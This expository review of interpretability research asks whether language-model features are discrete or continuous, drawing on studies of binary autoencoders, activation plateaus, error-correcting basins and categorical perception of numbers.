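Suppose a model has eight features, and between one and three are on for any token. There are 8 ways to choose one feature, 28 ways to choose two and 56 ways to choose three, which gives 92 permitted combinations out of the 255 that have at least one feature on. If every feature had a strength of either 0 or 1, the activation could take only 92 values, so the representation would be discrete.

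But the sparse-sum formula lets strengths take any positive value. With one feature on, the activation can lie anywhere along a ray. With two, it can be any sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ with positive strengths, and these sums fill a wedge of a plane. Three features fill a solid cone, provided their directions do not lie in one plane. Sparsity therefore restricts activations to 92 regions, but they can vary continuously within each region.

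The regions also touch. If "French" has a strength of 1 and "praise" shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01, the activation moves towards the ray for "French" alone. The number of active features changes only when "praise" reaches exactly zero, although the activations just before and after are almost identical. The combinations would be separate in practice only if active features also did not have very small strengths, which sparsity does not require.

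Real models would have far more combinations. The number of ways to choose 300 features from a million has 1,186 digits. This is still a tiny share of all possible combinations. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) explains that the combinations that never occur leave "holes" in the space, which a network can use to store more features in superposition.

Olah's examples also show that a code can be discrete without being sparse. Suppose neurons are either on or off, and each object has one of four colours and one of four shapes. A network could use 16 neurons, one for each coloured shape, and turn on one at a time. It could use eight neurons, one for each colour and one for each shape, and turn on two at a time. Or it could number the 16 objects and write each number in binary with four neurons, an average of two of which would be on. All three codes are fully discrete, but the four-neuron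 code is the least sparse. It also has no natural way to represent an object between two of the 16, such as a square with rounded corners.

### Do features have two strengths or many?

Autoencoder features usually vary in how strongly they activate. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) points out that this range can be very wide, so knowing when a feature is active is not enough to understand what it does. One would also have to explain the strength of its activation or show that the strength makes no difference.

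*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) summarises an experiment by Lindsey at Anthropic, which suggests that a feature's strength matters more in some ranges than in others. Removing a feature affected the model's performance much more than doubling its strength. We would expect this if later layers mostly respond to whether the feature is present. However, weakening a feature changed the model's output almost as much as removing it. Either the strength matters below its usual level, or the model has a threshold just below that level.

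In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tested the effect of restricting features to values of 0 or 1. They trained binary and ordinary versions of sparse autoencoders and transcoders (similar networks that predict a feed-forward block's output from its input) on small open language models. Inserting the binary versions into the models harmed next-word prediction more than inserting the ordinary ones, so the exact strengths of features contain information that the models use.

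The binary features were easier to explain on average; one responded to forms of the verb "search". But some binary features were on for more than half of all tokens and made little sense, whereas no feature in the matching ordinary transcoder was on for more than 10%. When Quirke and colleagues weighted features by how often they were on, the ordinary ones scored slightly better. They suspect that information normally stored in weak activations had moved into the very frequent binary features.

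By contrast, *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its two-valued features lost no more information than ordinary autoencoders did. This would not show that the model's own features are two-valued, because several binary features can together represent a graded one. Suppose a graded feature's strength is spread evenly between 0 and 1. One binary feature can indicate whether the strength is in the lower or upper half, which captures 75% of the variance. A second can split each half again, bringing the total to 94%, and a third brings it to 98%.

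Tests of whether on–off values are enough to detect a concept have had mixed results. After Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned their transcoders to disturb the model less, binary features did better than ordinary ones in three of four layers. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that probes did worse when ordinary features, combined over several tokens, were reduced to on–off values. This comparison is less favourable to binary features because the autoencoders were not trained with on–off values.

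Some signals in ordinary models are nearly binary. When Qwen2.5-7B compares two numbers, for example, it stores which one is larger in such a signal. This makes sense because the question has only two answers, even though the numbers lie on a continuous scale.

### Building discreteness into a network

Researchers can also force a model to use discrete states. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin et al., 2023) replaced the output of an attention head or feed-forward block with a combination of a few vectors from a learned list, called a codebook. If a block adds up 8 vectors from a list of 1,000, its output can take about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ values, and the block cannot produce anything between them.

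Quirke and colleagues describe the resulting features as highly interpretable and useful for steering. The experiment shows that a language model can work with discrete internal states after further training. Because the researchers imposed those states, the result is not evidence that ordinary models already have them.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes a similar attempt, using models in which most weights are zero. The researchers gradually turned every node into a step function with two possible outputs, l and r:

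output = l if x < (l + r)/2, and r otherwise

Models with fewer non-zero weights generally had simpler circuits, but models with more non-zero weights were easier to convert into models whose nodes take only two values. This is possibly because a two-valued node carries less information, so the model needs more connections to make up for it. Sparse connections and two-valued features may therefore be competing goals. This result concerns sparse weights, not how many features are active on a token.

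### Plateaus where small changes have little effect

The best evidence that ordinary models sometimes treat continuous activations like symbols comes from changing an activation gradually. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, used pairs of prompts that differed only in the last token, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They took the activations A and B at that token after the first layer, and ran the model on the first prompt with the activation replaced by

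A + α(B − A)

They raised α from 0 to 1 in small steps and measured how far the last layer's activation moved from its original position. For these prompts, it hardly moved at first, jumped near the middle, and then hardly moved again. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) had already reported such flat stretches, or plateaus, around activations in GPT-2.

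Training produces the plateaus. In models with random weights, the output moved almost steadily with α. The jump became sharper as two OLMo models trained for longer, and it was sharper in the larger models of both the OLMo and Qwen2 families. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other families, but not in Gemma. Hundreds or thousands of the gates in Qwen2's feed-forward blocks changed sign during an interpolation that contained only one jump, so the jump is not simply the effect of one neuron switching on.

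Some pairs of prompts have no plateau. When the last word changed from "mist" to "dust" after "a cloud of", the output of a small Qwen2 model moved almost steadily. Janiak and colleagues think the two activations lie in the same stable region. Small differences within such a region still change the model's output, so the region does not act as a single symbol.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, traced the effect through GPT-2 Large and found that each successive layer made the plateaus flatter and the jump sharper. When they held the output of the feed-forward blocks constant during the interpolation, the plateaus disappeared, while holding the attention output constant made little difference.

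Many weak steps can add up to something like a switch. Suppose every layer replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 3x² − 2x³. Starting at 0.40, five layers give 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03. Starting at 0.60, they give 0.65, 0.72, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97. Two values that started 0.20 apart end up close to 0 and 1.

### Do plateaus correct errors in features?

Heimersheim and Mendel suggested that plateaus might be a form of error correction. If the model removes small readings and keeps large ones, the interference from superposition cannot build up from layer to layer. A random change to an activation is usually spread thinly over many features, so the model should remove most of it. A change along one feature's direction should start to have an effect at a smaller size.

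Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this idea in six models. They took pairs of directions for concepts such as gender, wealth and particular languages, rotated activations towards each direction or a mixture of the two, and recorded the angle at which the effect in a late layer passed a threshold. Let x and y be the amounts of change along the two directions, each measured relative to the change that reaches the threshold alone. The points where a mixture reaches the threshold roughly follow the curve

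xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

If p is 2, the curve is a circle, and the model is equally sensitive to either concept and to a mixture of them. If p is above 2, a mixture has to be larger than either concept alone to have the same effect. As p grows, the curve approaches a square, which would mean each concept has its own independent threshold.

| Type of direction in Gemma 2 9B | Median p |
|---|---|
| Differences between matched prompts | 2.30 |
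| Frequently active autoencoder features | 2.19 |
| Directions chosen for their large effect on later layers | 2.16 |
| Averages of differences between random prompts | 2.02 |
| Random directions | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 1.97 |

The controls make this good evidence that models respond differently to some feature directions than to others. Heimersheim later lost confidence in an earlier comparison from the GPT-2 study, partly because of problems with its baseline, so the controls matter. But the difference is small. With p = 2.3, an even mixture has to be only about 5% larger than a change along one direction to have the same effect, compared with 41% if the thresholds were fully independent.

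Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think 2.3 is probably an underestimate, because their directions only approximate the model's true features. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when they used directions whose cosine similarity with the true ones was about 0.8. Even at p = 3.4, an even mixture would need to be only 15% larger. They also point out that the model might be pulling activations back to a curved surface instead of correcting separate linear features.

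### Separate regions for separate languages

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied whether the stable regions are separate. They traced a circle through two activations and measured how much a few layers stretched each small step. Between two activations from real text, they usually found a barrier where the layers stretched the space strongly. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance mostly shared one region. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUC of 0.94 or more in every model.

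In Llama 3.1 8B, activations from English, Chinese and Greek text lay in three separate regions, which the researchers call basins. This suggested that steering from English to Chinese could be improved by adding just enough of the steering vector to move each token's activation to the middle of the Chinese basin, instead of adding the same amount for every token.

| How the researchers chose the steering strength | Chinese output on Wikipedia | Chinese output on other web text |
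|---|---|---|
| Fixed, without tuning | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Enough to reach the Chinese basin | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Best strength for each token, found by trial | 79.1% | 82.4% |

Aiming for the basin worked slightly better than tuning one fixed strength, so the basins are of some practical use. But languages are a favourable case for discreteness, since few texts are halfway between English and Chinese. Finlayson and colleagues expect very similar activations, such as those for one word in slightly different contexts, to have a more complicated structure, possibly a curved surface.

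The term "basin" suggests that the layers pull activations towards a fixed point. *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (2026) found little sign of such points in four GPT-2 and Pythia models. Of 111 candidate directions, 91 were saddles, which attract nearby activations from some sides and repel them on others, and only 9 attracted them from every side. This does not contradict the plateau experiments, because a limited number of layers can bring activations closer together even if there is no point where they would settle.

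The number and size of the regions also depend on what counts as the same output, so *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) defines a basin only relative to a chosen measure and tolerance. If outputs count as the same when they share the most probable token, even a smooth model will have sharp boundaries, because its vocabulary is discrete. Janiak and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring distances between activations. But their interpolations between "very" and "in" pass through points that correspond to no word, so a jump there is not evidence of how the model processes the intermediate values of a graded concept.

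### Discrete states in a model of 3D shapes

In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report discrete features for position in space, which is a continuous property. Their network, Dora-VAE, is not a language model. It compresses a 3D object into a set of vectors, each linked to a point on the object, and then rebuilds the shape. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 features on vectors from 53,000 objects, allowing an average of eight active features per vector.

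Most features were active in stripes along one axis, as if each represented "the point is in this region", whereas one would expect a few features that grow steadily from left to right or from bottom to top. Gradually removing a striped feature made parts of the object disappear and reappear elsewhere instead of sliding.

Miao and colleagues then removed features in 5% steps in 848,000 tests. The reconstruction error typically rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The features with the largest effects had the sharpest transitions. They conclude that the features approximate discrete states.

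The stripes are weak evidence for this, because a sparse autoencoder can split a continuous quantity into separate features even if the network stores it continuously. The network also receives the coordinates in a positional encoding, which usually consists of waves that repeat along each axis, so some of the stripes may come from this encoding.

The S-shaped curves are better evidence because they show how the network responds to changes. But the network predicts which points in space lie inside the object, and a nearly yes-or-no output can itself produce sudden changes. Dora-VAE also adds random noise to its compressed vectors during training, which favors a decoder that ignores small changes. Most language models do not train with comparable noise, so the finding may not carry over to them.

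### Temperatures, ages and colours

Graded concepts are a harder test of the idea that models use near-discrete features. People divide temperatures into hot and cold, but 21 and 23 degrees are more alike than 23 and 40. A model could represent temperature continuously, or exaggerate the difference at the boundary between hot and cold. Psychologists call this exaggeration categorical perception, and have found it in how people hear speech sounds.

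Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, looked for it in six models with up to about 9 billion parameters. He measured the distances between activations for different numbers and compared two predictions. In one, the distance between numbers a and b depends only on |log a − log b|. The other adds a fixed amount if a boundary lies between them:

distance = |log a − log b| + 1, if a and b are on different sides of the boundary

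Adding a boundary at 100, where numbers gain a third digit, improved the correlation with the real distances by 0.16 to 0.48 in the five instruction-tuned models. A boundary at 10 also improved it in every model, but only by 0.02 to 0.09. For temperature, adding a boundary between cold and hot at about 22°C did not have this effect.

The models had a sharp division where the written form of the numbers changes, but not where people switch words. This division does not depend entirely on how the tokenizer splits numbers, since Llama 3 showed it at 10 even though both "9" and "10" are single tokens in that model. These results suggest that an apparent category in a model can come from how text is written rather than from the concept.

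In steering experiments by Bhalla and colleagues, which also covered ages and colours, the probabilities of temperature words changed smoothly as the steering moved from cold to hot. This also counts against discrete temperature features. However, these experiments started at layer 19, so fewer layers remained to create plateaus than in the experiments that started after the first layer. Their path also stayed close to activations from real sentences, unlike a straight line between "very" and "in". A direct comparison would use the same layers for both sets of experiments.

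An autoencoder could still make these concepts look discrete. Suppose it has age features centred on 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and can use only the closest one for each age. It would then represent ages 39 and 41 with different features, but 21 and 39 with the same one. A researcher who looked only at which features were active might conclude that the model sorts people into five age groups.

To test whether such groups exist in the model and not only in the autoencoder, a researcher could compare raw activations for every age from 1 to 99. If the model has a boundary at 40, the difference between the activations for 39 and 40 should be unusually large, and moving an activation across the boundary should change the output suddenly. The first digit also changes at 40, so the test should include ages written as words and people described only by their year of birth. A boundary at the same age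 in all three versions would be much better evidence of a category in the model than one that appeared only with digits.
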